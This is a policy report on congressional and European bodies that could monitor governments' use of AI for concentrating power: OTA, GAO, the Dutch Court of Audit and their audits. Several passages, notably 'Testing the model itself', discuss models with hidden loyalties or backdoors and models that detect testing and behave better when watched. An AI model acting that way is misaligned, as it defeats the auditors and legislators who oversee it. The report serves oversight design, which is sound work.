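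The *Technology Assessment Act of 1972* put OTA under a board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties in each chamber. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate. The board appointed OTA's director for six years but could dismiss him sooner, and the Act doesn't limit the grounds.

A committee chair could request an OTA study personally or on behalf of the ranking member or a majority of the committee. OTA's board could also commission one, as could its director after consulting the board. In practice the chair and the ranking member usually asked together, according to *The Assessment Process*, OTA's own account, archived by Princeton University. OTA's staff checked that interest was "broad and bipartisan" before the board made the final decision. A study of whether the president was gaining unchecked control of the state would have difficulty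 passing that test, because the president's party would probably see the question itself as an attack.

OTA had a staff of about 200, two-thirds of them researchers. Of the researchers, 58 per cent had doctorates and about 40 per cent were temporary recruits for particular studies. Nearly 5,000 outsiders a year took part in its panels and workshops. Each major study had an advisory panel of experts and interested parties, and OTA didn't ask the panel's members to agree.

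A full OTA assessment took one to two years. Outside experts reviewed the draft, the director approved it, and the board authorised its release to the requesting committee and then to the public. OTA set out policy options but didn't recommend one. Its budget grew from $2 million in fiscal year 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995 (about $33 million in 2019 prices).

On paper, OTA also had strong rights to information. Under the Act, executive agencies "shall furnish" what OTA requests. A president or budget director can stop GAO from suing by issuing a certificate. The Act has no such provision for OTA, but it also doesn't set out a way for OTA to sue. The board could issue a subpoena by majority vote, but it had six voting members from each party, so neither party could do this alone. That made it hard for one party to use OTA against the other, but it would also let the president's party block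 a demand for, say, the user list of an AI system in the White House.

Two other provisions of the Technology Assessment Act would hinder a monitor. The first lets OTA's board withhold a report from the public under any exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, including the one for internal deliberations. The second bars OTA from operating "laboratories, pilot plants, or test facilities", which could easily include a set of computers for testing AI models. OTA can hire contractors, so it could pay a university or a company to run the tests. Dillingham and colleagues suggest a revived OTA as one possible home for a team that tests government models, but Congress would probably need to lift the ban first.

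### The surveys of the 1980s

The closest OTA came to monitoring the concentration of power was a mid-1980s study of federal information technology and civil liberties. A subcommittee of the Democratic-controlled House and a committee of the Republican-controlled Senate requested it. OTA published the results in several reports, beginning with *Electronic Surveillance and Civil Liberties* (1985).

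OTA found that many of the figures it needed on how agencies used information technology didn't exist. It wrote its own questionnaire, tried it out on four agencies, and in April 1985 sent it to 13 cabinet departments and 20 independent agencies, giving them five weeks to reply. OTA reproduced the questions in *Electronic Record Systems and Individual Privacy* (1986), and many of them would still be useful. OTA asked which computerised records an agency kept for law enforcement or intelligence, who used them, and what rules governed access. It also asked whether the agency used software to profile people likely to do something of interest to it, what legal authority it had for this, and what penalties followed for the people the software picked out.

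About a quarter of the units that replied, 35 of 142, used or planned to use electronic surveillance. The FBI had nine types of surveillance technology and planned to add eight more. No unit used AI for surveillance yet, but three planned to use AI or expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists. Thirty-six units together ran 85 computerised record systems for law enforcement, investigation or intelligence, with about 288 million records on as many as 114 million people. OTA asked for statistics on how complete and accurate these records were, but none of the operators supplied any, and most didn't keep them.

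The survey had large gaps. OTA left out the CIA, the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency because it wanted an unclassified study. The housing department, the Internal Revenue Service, the army and the navy didn't respond to the questions about their largest systems of personal records. These were serious omissions, because a tax authority and two armed services are obvious places to look for abuse of state power. OTA also told agencies not to collect new data for the survey, so it could only learn what they already knew.

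Still, OTA published its surveillance report six months after sending out the questionnaire, while GAO's audits of DOGE took 12 to 18 months. This comparison overstates OTA's advantage in speed, because GAO was trying to check what agencies said against their logs, whereas OTA mostly had to rely on what they reported.

OTA could produce reliable figures when it saw the underlying records. For a 1982 study, it sampled federal and state criminal history records and found errors in about a fifth of them. It also found that 5.8 per cent of the entries it checked in the FBI's file of wanted persons were invalid. FBI auditors later checked entries from five states and found that 5.5 per cent were invalid.

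The 1986 report also examined how the executive supervised itself. Congress had made OMB responsible for overseeing how agencies handled personal data, but OTA found that OMB wasn't effectively monitoring even basics such as record quality, and that nobody else in government regularly collected this information. Only 3 of 37 agencies reported studying costs and benefits before matching records from different databases. By linking their files, agencies were rapidly creating what OTA called a "de facto national database" on most Americans. Forty years later, the Senate report on DOGE raised a similar concern about the alleged "master database" at the Social Security Administration.

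OTA described its survey as a one-time exercise. A second report from the same assessment, *Management, Security, and Congressional Oversight* (1986), reused the survey's answers but added no second year of data. A monitor would need to ask the same questions every year, and OTA's system of separately approved studies, many with temporary staff, wasn't designed for that.

One ambitious option in the studies was for Congress to approve particular uses of databases for surveillance, which is close to O'Keefe's 2026 proposal that it approve the most sensitive government AI systems one at a time. Another was an independent data protection board, which Congress never created. In 1986 Congress did pass the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which extended the wiretapping law to email and mobile phone calls. Legislators had introduced that bill a month before OTA published its surveillance report,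 so the report wasn't the source of the idea, but it supplied evidence that the old law had gaps.

### Why Congress closed it

In January 1995 Republicans took control of the House for the first time in 40 years, after promising to cut the cost of government. Graves and Schuman (2020), in *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, think Congress abolished OTA mainly as a symbol, because cutting one of its own agencies let it claim the moral authority to make deeper cuts in the executive branch. OTA took up less than one per cent of the legislative budget and served committees more than ordinary members, so few people in Congress had a strong reason to defend it. A witness from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told legislators that OTA did useful work but they should abolish it anyway.

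Critics also said OTA was slow. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, wrote that its reports too often arrived well after Congress had made decisions. OTA tried to compensate with briefings, testimony and shorter papers, but a two-year study can easily finish after the relevant vote.

Representative Ron Packard, who managed the bill that removed OTA's funding, argued that OTA duplicated work that GAO, the Congressional Research Service and others could do. GAO was slow to replace OTA's work, producing only 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, but it hadn't inherited OTA's staff or budget. An attempt to move a smaller version of OTA into the Congressional Research Service nearly succeeded, according to Graves and Schuman, but the Librarian of Congress opposed it.

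The charge of bias did more lasting damage. It arose largely from OTA's work on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. OTA published a sceptical paper on space-based weapons by Ashton Carter, who later became defence secretary. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation accused OTA staff of putting politics ahead of analysis and of disclosing sensitive information. Experts from the missile defence office and the Los Alamos laboratory questioned the paper's accuracy. OTA's director asked three analysts to review it. They praised the paper and advised him not to withdraw it, but Heritage objected that all three were unsympathetic to missile defence.

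Disputes like this are hard to settle because only experts can judge the paper, and most of them already have a view on the programme. The accusation also lasted for decades. A Republican representative was still referring to the 1984 Heritage paper at a hearing in December 2019, according to Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* (2020). Carter had only questioned whether a president's favourite weapons would work. A report that a president had removed the human checks on prosecutions would probably make OTA far more enemies.

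The political scientist Bruce Bimber argued in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that OTA survived as long as it did by staying neutral. An adviser inside the executive can gain by supporting the policies of the one leader they serve, but OTA served many committees whose leaders disagreed, so taking sides was dangerous. Consistent with Bimber's account, OTA habitually offered options without recommending one, and both sides of a debate often cited the same OTA report.

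Neutrality didn't save OTA when a new majority wanted something small to cut. An office like OTA could also be a timid monitor. If it survives by avoiding offence to either party, its staff will be tempted to study the government's use of AI in hospitals and avoid studying its use in the president's office.

### Ways to replace it

Congress stopped funding OTA but never repealed the 1972 Act that created it, so Congress could reopen the office by appointing a board and restoring its funding. It could instead rely on GAO, or do both.

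GAO set up its science team, Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics, at Congress's direction and planned to expand it to 140 analysts. According to *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025), the team published close to 40 technology assessments between 2019 and September 2025, as well as two-page explainers on subjects such as AI agents. Its biggest advantage as a monitor is that, as part of GAO, it can use GAO's right to see agency records. Its future depends on GAO's budget, and in 2025 the comptroller general warned that proposed cuts would force GAO to reduce its science work.

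Michael McCord, who served on an expert panel that reviewed Congress's scientific advice, has said that GAO is designed to look backward rather than assess what may lie ahead. This is a weakness if legislators want advice on how to regulate a technology that hardly anyone uses yet. It matters less for monitoring, because user lists and logs record what has already happened.

A new OTA could work on technology full time and build its own network of outside experts. Zach Graves, who co-wrote *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, told Transformer that a modern equivalent would need closer to $100 million a year, which is much more than supporters of a revival have asked for.

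Graves and Schuman would prefer to have GAO's team study federal programmes and spending, and a smaller new office look ahead at emerging technologies. They also want the new office to serve ordinary members of Congress as well as committees, and its director to have more power. Under their plan, GAO would do most of the monitoring of government AI. The new office could tell GAO what to look for, such as a technique that lets a model detect an auditor and behave better during a test.

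### Where revival stands

Supporters of OTA have been asking for the same $6 million since 2019. The House included the money in a spending bill that year, but the final law gave OTA nothing and GAO an extra $40 million. A review by the National Academy of Public Administration helped decide the outcome. It recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service and creating a science adviser's office for Congress. The reviewers said they hadn't evaluated reviving OTA, because Congress had spent years building up GAO's capacity instead.

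Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, asked for the money again in his April 2024 testimony, or at least for a follow-up to that review (Takano, 2024). In May 2025, 34 House Democrats signed a letter requesting $6 million for fiscal year 2026 (Takano, Beyer and colleagues, 2025). If Graves's estimate is right, this would fund a full-sized office for about three weeks a year, so in practice it would pay for a director and a few staff to plan the rest.

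Takano has also proposed a bill to rename OTA the Congressional Office of Technology and update its duties. It had 51 co-sponsors in the Congress that began in 2019, 31 in the next and 11 in the one after. In late 2025 Takano's office told Duffany that it planned to reintroduce the bill "later this Congress", which ends in early January 2027, when any bill that hasn't passed lapses. Support has weakened in the Senate too, where Thom Tillis, a Republican who had sponsored the Senate version twice, didn't intend to do so again.

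From January the Democrats will control both chambers and could put the $6 million into a spending bill, but they would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. An OTA that one party revived to examine the other party's president would also start with the reputation for partisanship that hurt the old one.

Other proposals would not use the Office of Technology Assessment name. In July 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created, offered two draft bills to potential sponsors. The *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* would write GAO's science team into law. This would make it harder for a future comptroller general to dissolve the team, although Congress could still cut its budget. The commission's fact sheet presents the team as an unbiased source of analysis for all congressional offices and committees. The companion bill,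 which the commission describes in its *Tech CONNECT Act fact sheet* (2026), would set up the science adviser's office that the 2019 review recommended.

Wilson (2026), testifying in March for POPVOX, a civic technology group, proposed a new body called C-TECH. Wilson compared it to GAO and the other support agencies, which Congress created when it lacked expertise. But the argument for C-TECH is about AI's effects on Congress itself, including a surge of messages from constituents. C-TECH might help legislators understand a monitor's findings, but examining the executive's AI would be a separate task.

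### Parliamentary science offices in Europe

Several European parliaments set up science offices in the 1980s and 1990s and, unlike Congress, kept them. The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) began in 1989 with charitable money, and Parliament made it permanent in 2001. Its small team of advisers, joined by doctoral students on short fellowships, interviews academics, companies, officials and campaigners, then writes briefings of a few pages. Outside experts check each briefing. A board of MPs, peers and independent specialists oversees the choice of subjects.

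POST can ask a department how it uses AI, but the department doesn't have to answer. Unlike the National Audit Office, POST has no legal right to documents. It's also too small to follow every department from year to year, although it could help a select committee decide what to ask.

Germany's office dates from 1990. A research institute in Karlsruhe runs it for the Bundestag under contract, so the researchers don't work directly for politicians. The office can publish longer studies than POST but, like POST, it can't audit ministries. A parliamentary committee chooses the topics, and the parties usually try to agree on them. This protects the office from accusations of bias, but it might also allow a governing party to block a study of the chancellor's own use of AI.

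In France's office, created in 1983, 18 deputies and 18 senators lead the studies themselves, with help from staff and scientists. They can inspect state bodies and demand documents, except on military matters and state security. If officials resist, the members can ask for the powers of a parliamentary committee of inquiry for up to six months. France's office suggests that a parliament can combine technology assessment with a right of access. But the exceptions cover the army and the intelligence services, where a small group could do the most harm with AI. Members of the governing majority would also help decide whether to use the powers.

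### What could an office do without access rights?

An office that can't demand records can still use published documents, expert judgement and whatever departments will tell it. How useful these sources are depends on which route to concentrated power the office is trying to monitor.

| Route | What a science office could do | What it probably couldn't find out |
|---|---|---|
| Systems loyal to one leader | Compare published model specifications and contracts; explain how to test a system with unlawful orders | The system's unpublished instructions, and who has changed them |
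| Obedient systems in place of officials | Ask every department each year which human approvals it has removed | Whether the answers are complete |
| Hidden loyalties | Commission research on detection; pay outside experts to test models on public sale | Whether a ministry's model differs from the public version |
| Exclusive access | Estimate how far the strongest known models are ahead of what the public can use | Who in government uses the strongest models, and for what |

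The annual survey would be the most valuable of these, and OTA's 1985 work is a reasonable model for it. Refusals to answer would also be informative if the office published them. If an immigration department reported for four years that an official approves every deportation order, then left that question blank in the fifth, the office couldn't explain the change, but legislators would have a reason to send an auditor to the department.

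A survey is much better at detecting the slow erosion of checks on government than a deliberate plot. An official who has replaced 200 caseworkers with software may gladly report the savings without thinking of the caseworkers as a check on the minister. Someone who has secretly made a model loyal to another party won't disclose it in a survey. To detect that, a monitor needs access to the model, its logs and the people who trained it, and a science office could only advise on how to use that access.

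The office should ask about planned uses of AI as well as current ones. OTA did so in 1985 and learned that three units wanted to use AI or expert systems for surveillance, though none had yet done so. If a department says it plans to remove a human approval step next year, legislators still have time to object.

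## Do public auditors have the skill to examine AI systems?

Public auditors can already check whether agencies list and manage their uses of AI, and some can examine the controls around a single system in detail. It's much less clear that they can test a frontier model. But to monitor power concentration, they mostly need to know who can use a system and who has changed it, which auditors have long checked for payroll and tax systems.

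The work falls into three kinds, which call for different staff and different access.

| Kind of work | Typical question | Staff | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory audit | Has the agency listed its AI uses and made somebody responsible for them? | General auditors | Lists, policies, contracts, interviews |
| Control audit | Who can use or change this system, and does anyone check its results? | IT auditors, privacy specialists, data analysts | Permissions, change records, logs, design documents |
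| Model test | Does the system treat similar cases differently, or hide some of its behaviour? | Statisticians for simple systems, machine-learning researchers for frontier models | A working copy and its data; for hidden behaviour, also the weights and training data |

### GAO's inventory audits

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) compared the AI inventories of 23 civilian agencies with the rules for compiling them. Twenty agencies reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, about 200 of them in operation. Only five gave complete information on every use. The other 15 inventories had gaps or errors, such as not listing a project's stage, and two of them included systems that the agencies later decided weren't AI.

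GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. Ten agencies agreed, three partly agreed, four took no position and one disagreed. OMB accepted one recommendation and rejected another because it thought a new executive order had already dealt with the problem. Agencies that agreed didn't always fix the problems quickly. In March 2024 the Department of Homeland Security sent GAO its latest inventory in response, and the auditors found it still had gaps.

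A careful auditor with no technical training could do most of this work. But checking the entries on a list reveals little about what the agency left off it. GAO learned more at the Small Business Administration (SBA) because its auditors also looked at the agency's internal records and questioned officials about the years when the agency published nothing.

According to GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* (May 2026), SBA officials believed the agency had no AI uses to report from 2021 to 2023, but it had adopted a machine-learning tool in 2021 to prevent fraud in pandemic loans. Officials missed the tool because they hadn't asked about AI outside the chief information officer's office. In 2024 the agency compiled an internal list of 21 uses and promised on its website to publish an inventory by December, but none appeared. Officials couldn't explain why, because nobody had documented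 the decisions and the staff responsible had left. FedScoop reports that the agency changed its chief information officer several times early in Trump's second term.

GAO recommended that the SBA write down its procedures and say who is responsible for the inventory. The agency agreed, and a bill in the U.S. Congress would require it to follow the recommendation and send legislators a plan within 45 days.

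The SBA's failure looks careless rather than sinister. Even so, an agency that doesn't know it uses AI can't tell a monitor who controls that AI. The SBA also lost track of its decisions within about two years, so a monitor that arrives late may find nothing left to audit. GAO's audit took 20 months, although it also covered possible uses of AI in small-business programmes.

### The purchasing audit

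For its April 2026 report on AI purchasing, GAO's auditors read the contracts for 13 purchases at the Pentagon, the homeland security and veterans' departments and the General Services Administration. They chose these for a mix of technologies, stages of development and effects on citizens, so the sample doesn't represent federal purchasing as a whole. They found most of the nine civilian purchases in public inventories and news reports, and agency leaders suggested one that was missing from the public inventory. The four Pentagon purchases came from the department's classified list.

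The auditors then analysed 44 contracts and other agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025, and interviewed the officials who worked on them. In some cases a company had offered an agency AI that it hadn't asked for. The main finding was that the four agencies weren't systematically collecting lessons from their purchases, such as which contract terms on data rights or testing had worked. All four agreed to start doing so.

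These contract terms often determine whether GAO can see a company's logs. The auditors could have counted how many of the same 44 agreements let the agency obtain the logs, how many let outsiders test the model, and how many specify who may change its instructions. That would have taken extra time but no machine-learning expertise. GAO's report answered questions from two senators, who had asked about purchasing but not about control.

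### GAO's AI Accountability Framework

GAO has had a method for examining individual systems since 2021, when it published its AI Accountability Framework. The framework has four parts, each with recommended practices, questions for auditors and ways of collecting evidence:

- Governance covers goals, roles and responsibilities, including who answers for the system.
- Data covers whether the information used to build and run the system is reliable and representative.
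- Performance covers whether the system produces results consistent with the programme's objectives, and includes bias and human supervision.
- Monitoring covers whether the system keeps working as conditions change, and whether the agency still needs it.

An auditor could use this framework to learn a lot about the housing department's imaginary fraud model from the earlier section on GAO's powers. They would ask who was responsible for it, what data it used and when an official had to review its choices. But the framework is meant to establish whether a system achieves the agency's objectives, so an auditor could work through all four parts without asking whether the housing secretary, acting alone, should be able to rewrite the model's instructions.

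### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit has published some of the most detailed control audits. It began by asking every ministry what kinds of algorithms it used. The court's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) reports that its auditors could analyse the algorithms they examined, which were not "black boxes". They also developed standards for later audits.

The court (the Algemene Rekenkamer in Dutch) then applied those standards to nine algorithms. For the full report, *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), the auditors looked for systems that were in use, had a large effect on people or businesses, and seemed likely to have problems. They also wanted a variety of technologies and policy areas. They scored each system on governance, data and the model, privacy, and IT management, and considered ethical questions under each heading.

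The Netherlands Court of Audit reported in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) that three of the nine algorithms it examined met the basic requirements.

| What the algorithm did | Result |
|---|---|
| Forecast where and when crime was likely (police) | Failed on several counts; the police didn't check it for bias |
| Searched for earlier registrations of migrants | Failed on several counts; no agreement with the outside supplier on who was responsible for what |
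| Checked the quality of passport photographs | Failed on several counts; the agency couldn't verify the results itself |
| Assessed claims for housing benefit, state pensions and pandemic aid to businesses (three systems) | Failed because of weak IT controls |
| Assessed drivers' medical fitness, addressed traffic fines, and flagged welfare payments for checking (three systems) | Met the requirements |

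The most important result for a monitor is that six of the nine organisations didn't know which employees had access to the algorithm and its data. The auditors treated this mainly as a security problem, since an intruder could damage or steal data. It's also a problem of political control, because these organisations can't rule out that a minister's adviser has access.

The auditors also used interviews and internal documents to trace how one system fitted into officials' work. When a business applied for pandemic aid, a risk model compared its application with other government records. Businesses rated low-risk got their money within five days without an official looking at the case, while officials decided the high-risk cases. A monitor could use the same methods to find out where AI has replaced officials' judgement in deportations or prosecutions.

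However, these results are weak evidence of how well auditors could examine modern AI. The Algemene Rekenkamer classed seven of the nine systems as technically simple, such as decision trees and programs that match records from two databases. The other two, used for passport photographs and crime forecasts, were more complex, but neither made decisions automatically. The court also warned against drawing conclusions about the whole government from these nine systems, which it had picked for their risks.

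According to the Netherlands Court of Audit, the minister responsible for digitisation acted immediately on the findings and promised to work with the organisations on the shortcomings. The auditors pointed out that switching an algorithm off also has drawbacks. When the pensions agency stopped using one for a different benefit, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

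### The newer Dutch audits

The Netherlands Court of Audit has included AI in its annual audits since 2022, according to *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*, an article in the journal of the international association of public auditors. For the court's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 organisations reported 433 systems that they were using or had used, 167 of them experimental. Only 5 per cent of the systems were in the public register of algorithms. The organisations hadn't weighed the risks of more than half of their systems against the benefits, and they had an incentive to classify systems as low risk.

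In May 2026 the court published two more control audits, with very different results. One covered software that the Dutch customs service uses to look for illegal shipments of strategic goods, such as weapons and advanced chips. The software consists of fairly simple rules, called risk profiles, that select shipments for inspection. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Financiën en NS* reports that the auditors checked whether customs was controlling 50 risks. Customs met none of the standards for IT management, which cover access rights, passwords, changes to the software and logging. If somebody altered a profile, nobody could find out afterwards who had done it or when.

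The auditors also compared some of the profiles with their results. Most of these profiles produced at most one match in 2024. One had the wrong settings, which caused all but one of its matches. The customs service couldn't show whether the profiles helped it catch anything. For security reasons, the auditors didn't reveal how the profiles worked, but they published the control failures. Auditors of military or police AI could often do the same, since they can report that nobody tracks changes to a system without revealing what it looks for.

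The other audit covered iTrechter, which the Dutch police use to search data from sensors, such as number-plate cameras, for patterns that suggest crime. According to the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, the police controlled most of the 48 risks wholly or partly. A public prosecutor has to approve each new profile before the police can use it, and no profile may run for more than a year. After a match, officers can use their powers only if they also see other suspicious behaviour.

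The police had still not carried out a privacy assessment that the law requires. Their software was so old that it might fail beyond repair, and they had been planning to replace it for five years. They also didn't track what happened after each match, so nobody could say how often the system was right.

Within weeks, the digital affairs committee of the Dutch lower house sent the auditors questions. The auditors' replies of 9 June, published in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), said that the police had not explicitly justified the personal data used in about half of the profiles examined, and had no safeguards against indirect discrimination, where a neutral-looking rule mostly affects one group. The auditors also admitted that they hadn't examined how the cameras worked.

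The Netherlands Court of Audit has a practical advantage over the UK's National Audit Office in examining police systems, because British law excludes chief constables from the NAO's value-for-money examinations. The iTrechter audit is also a good example of what a monitor should record, since the prosecutor's approval is an outside check on the police. If a later government removed that check, an auditor who asked the same questions again would notice. But the court has tended to pick different algorithms in different years, which is sensible for finding faults across a large government but makes it hard to detect a gradual loss of checks on one system.

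### Audit methods in other countries

Other European auditors have developed similar methods. Norway's national auditor, the Riksrevisjonen, asks in its *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI* whether people affected by an automated decision can contest it and demand that a human step in. It also asks whether the data used to develop a model represent the people it will be applied to.

The audit offices of Norway, Germany, Finland, the Netherlands and the UK wrote a joint guide to auditing machine learning. *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, a page on the guide by Germany's Bundesrechnungshof, explains that the five offices drew on their own pilot projects and audits. The guide lists suggested audit topics and testing methods. Readers need some knowledge of quantitative methods but not expertise in machine learning, according to the AI Standards Hub's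 *Auditing machine learning algorithms*.

That is encouraging for an audit office that can't hire many specialists. It's harder to tell how often these offices have used the methods to inspect the code or data of a system in use. Local auditors have done relevant work too. The Algemene Rekenkamer cites an investigation by Rotterdam's city auditor that led to press reports of biased results in welfare fraud detection.

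### Testing the model itself

Auditors have long experience with software that follows written rules, which they can usually read. The National Audit Office's *How to audit artificial intelligence models* explains that machine learning is different because the system develops its own rules from data. An auditor then has to learn what the system does partly by trying it out.

Detecting unequal treatment mostly takes skill in statistics. Suppose a system meant to flag suspicious grant applications flags 30 per cent of those from towns run by the opposition but only 20 per cent of the others. With about 300 randomly chosen applications from each group, an auditor would have roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. The auditor would then have to rule out innocent explanations, for example by changing only the town's name on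 each application and running the system again. A good statistician could do this with a working copy of the system and no knowledge of how developers train large models.

Hidden behaviour is much harder to find this way. If a backdoor responds to a phrase that appears in one request out of a million, 10,000 ordinary test requests would have about a 1 per cent chance of triggering it. Testers therefore need the weights and training data, as in the experiment Dillingham and colleagues described, and people who know how to search them. A frontier model may also detect that it's being tested and behave better than usual.

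None of the GAO and Dutch audits described above tested a frontier model, and it is unclear whether any public auditor has. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute test such models routinely. Methods for auditing them are starting to appear. An article co-written by Van der Merwe proposes a framework for public auditors that covers a system's whole life cycle and includes generative AI. But auditors would still need people who could carry out the tests and access to the models.

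### Who would do the work?

GAO's science and technology team is about as large as the UK institute's technical staff, but it advises Congress on every kind of science and technology. GAO has its own salary scales, but federal law caps them, so it can't match what AI companies pay. Most of the rest of the US government is no better off, since GAO has reported a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise.

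GAO partly makes up for this with outside experts. For the small-business report, it chose 11 experts from 49 candidates and met them online on two days in the summer of 2025. They discussed what AI might do for small-business programmes and what could go wrong, which is a reasonable use of a panel. But they didn't inspect any systems, and two days wouldn't be enough to do so.

Outside experts may also have conflicts of interest. One member of that panel was OpenAI's head of government success and AI adoption. GAO listed every member's employer, so readers can take this into account, and the panel gave only general advice. A conflict would matter much more if GAO asked someone from an AI company to help decide whether their employer's model, or a rival's, had a hidden loyalty. Academics would often be a safer choice, though many depend on AI companies for funding or access.

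AI may reduce the shortage, because models can already read large amounts of code and sort through logs faster than people can. But GAO would need to choose such tools carefully. If auditors used a developer's model to look for faults in that developer's product, a hidden loyalty might affect both the product and the audit.

### Authorised control

The larger problem is that most audits don't cover power. In inventory audits, auditors mainly ask whether agencies have followed the reporting rules. GAO's purchasing audit dealt with cost, competition and shared lessons. The Dutch auditors come closer because they examine access rights and change records, which show who controls a system, but they use them to check whether an unauthorised person could get in.

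Everyone involved in a concentration of power may be authorised to use the system. Suppose the Dutch customs service fixed all the faults the auditors found. It would keep a complete list of users, record every change and require the finance minister's approval for each new risk profile. The minister could then approve a profile that selects shipments from companies that fund the opposition. The change would have followed the correct procedure, the log would be accurate and nobody would have broken in, so an auditor who checked only the IT controls might well give the system a good score.

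The Dutch standards do cover discrimination and whether an algorithm serves its stated purpose, so a thorough auditor might find this profile by other means. But they would be more likely to find it if they had to ask a few direct questions about each important system:

- Who can change its instructions without anyone else's consent?
- Which of those people did the head of government or a minister appoint?
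- Can an official refuse to act on its output, and has anyone done so in the past year?
- Which human approvals has the agency removed since the last audit?
- Who could switch the system off if the minister wanted it to keep running?

General auditors could answer most of these questions from interviews, permissions and staffing records. GAO and the NAO could add them to their audits without a new law, as long as the NAO didn't criticise the policy behind the arrangements. Auditors don't yet ask them routinely, which seems to be due more to habit and to what legislators request than to a lack of skill.

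### What hiring could fix

More technical staff would help most with control audits and tests for unequal treatment. A team of perhaps 20 IT auditors, statisticians and machine-learning engineers could examine several important systems a year and re-examine them regularly. They could check whether a log is complete, compare a model's decisions with the published criteria, and notice when an agency's explanation makes no technical sense. If an agency volunteered a working copy of its system, the team could also test whether it follows unlawful orders.

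Finding hidden loyalties in frontier models would take more people, more computing power and the cooperation of developers. A public auditor could build such a team but would struggle to keep it with capped salaries. It might do better to hire a few people who can design tests and judge the results, and pay others to run the tests.

Legislators would have to grant GAO and the NAO an explicit right to run their own tests on a department's model or to demand a developer's weights, or require it in contracts. Hiring alone wouldn't give auditors that right. Legislators would also need to make agencies keep logs and change records, because even an excellent engineer can't reconstruct an unrecorded change.

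Regular monitoring also needs a mandate to last. An audit office's next head can drop it, and at GAO, requests from congressional committees can displace it. A legal duty to report every year would protect the work from both. The law could also specify what auditors measure, such as the number of decisions that no longer need a human's approval. Otherwise, auditors would have to decide how much control is too much for one official, a question that isn't technical and that many would be reluctant to answer.

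## Does answering to a legislature make a monitor partisan?

Parties in Congress influence what GAO examines more than what it finds. They request most of its studies, vote on its budget every year, and help choose its head. GAO is most exposed to partisan influence in the choice of its head, because the president nominates the candidate. In November 2026, President Trump nominated one of his own budget officials for the 15-year term.

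### Who decides what GAO studies?

GAO gives first priority to mandates from Congress, which can come from statutes, resolutions or committee reports. Requests from senior congressional leaders and committee leaders come next, followed by requests from individual members. GAO's 2004 rules put ranking members in the same tier as committee chairs. GAO (2017) has since updated the rules but still accepts ranking members' requests, as it did for the DOGE audits.

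GAO's own policy gives ranking members this position, and the statute doesn't mention them. A new comptroller general could give their requests the lowest priority without asking Congress. A majority could get much the same result by ordering so many other studies that GAO had no staff left for the minority's requests. Either way, GAO would never get to the minority's request for an audit of the president's AI systems, and nobody would have to cancel it.

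The party that requests an audit doesn't necessarily get the answer it wants. Democrats requested the labour board audit, for example, but the auditors found that nobody from DOGE had signed in during the review period, which offered little evidence of a scandal.

### Is GAO biased against Republicans?

In September 2026 GAO found that Trump had illegally cancelled $810 million in spending without Congress's approval. Vought, the budget director, replied that GAO had become "hyper partisan" and based its legal assessments on whether a Democrat was in the White House (Krawzak 2026, *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*).

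GAO's earlier legal decisions don't fit that description very well. In 2014 it found that President Obama's Pentagon had broken the law by exchanging five Guantánamo detainees for a captured American soldier without giving Congress the required notice. In 2020 it found that Trump's budget office had illegally withheld military aid from Ukraine. A year later it cleared President Biden of breaking the same budget law by pausing work on Trump's border wall, and Republicans objected.

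These few decisions can't prove that GAO is neutral. Counting its adverse decisions under each president wouldn't prove it either, because an administration that disputes Congress's control of spending will probably break spending laws more often. A fairer test would compare how GAO treated similar conduct under different presidents. A monitor of government AI could make that comparison easier by asking every administration the same questions.

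### Money

GAO gets most of its money from the annual bill that funds the legislative branch, so a hostile majority can try to cut that funding every year. In June 2025 the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would have cut it by 49 per cent, from $811.9 million to $415.4 million, for fiscal year 2026. GAO has about 3,000 employees and spends most of its budget on them, so it would probably have lost more than a thousand of them.

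The Senate, also under Republican control, did not agree to this. The law Congress passed in November 2025 gave GAO $811.9 million, the same as the year before, which was a small cut after inflation.

The proposal doesn't seem to have silenced GAO, which published all its critical DOGE audits the following year. But outsiders can't see whether it avoided other subjects. Congress had already closed OTA by defunding it, so GAO's managers have reason to take such threats seriously.

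### Bowsher v. Synar

A comptroller general is very hard to remove. Under *31 USC 703*, Congress can do so by impeachment or, after a hearing, by joint resolution. The resolution must be based on permanent disability, inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance, or a felony or conduct involving moral turpitude. The section gives the president no power to dismiss one.

The Supreme Court examined this arrangement in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986). A 1985 deficit law had the comptroller general calculate how much federal spending to cut and required the president to order those cuts. The Court ruled this unconstitutional by seven votes to two, reasoning that carrying out a law is an executive job, which Congress can't give to an officer it can remove. The majority thought that grounds for removal such as "inefficiency" were broad enough to let Congress dismiss a comptroller general for displeasing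 it.

Justice Byron White dissented, partly because removing the comptroller general by joint resolution requires the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. He thought this gave Congress little practical control over the comptroller general. Congress has never removed one, which seems to support his view.

The ruling means that GAO can tell Congress that an agency has removed the human check from a prosecution system, but Congress can't give GAO the power to order the agency to restore that check. The order would have to come from elsewhere, such as a court or a new law passed by Congress.

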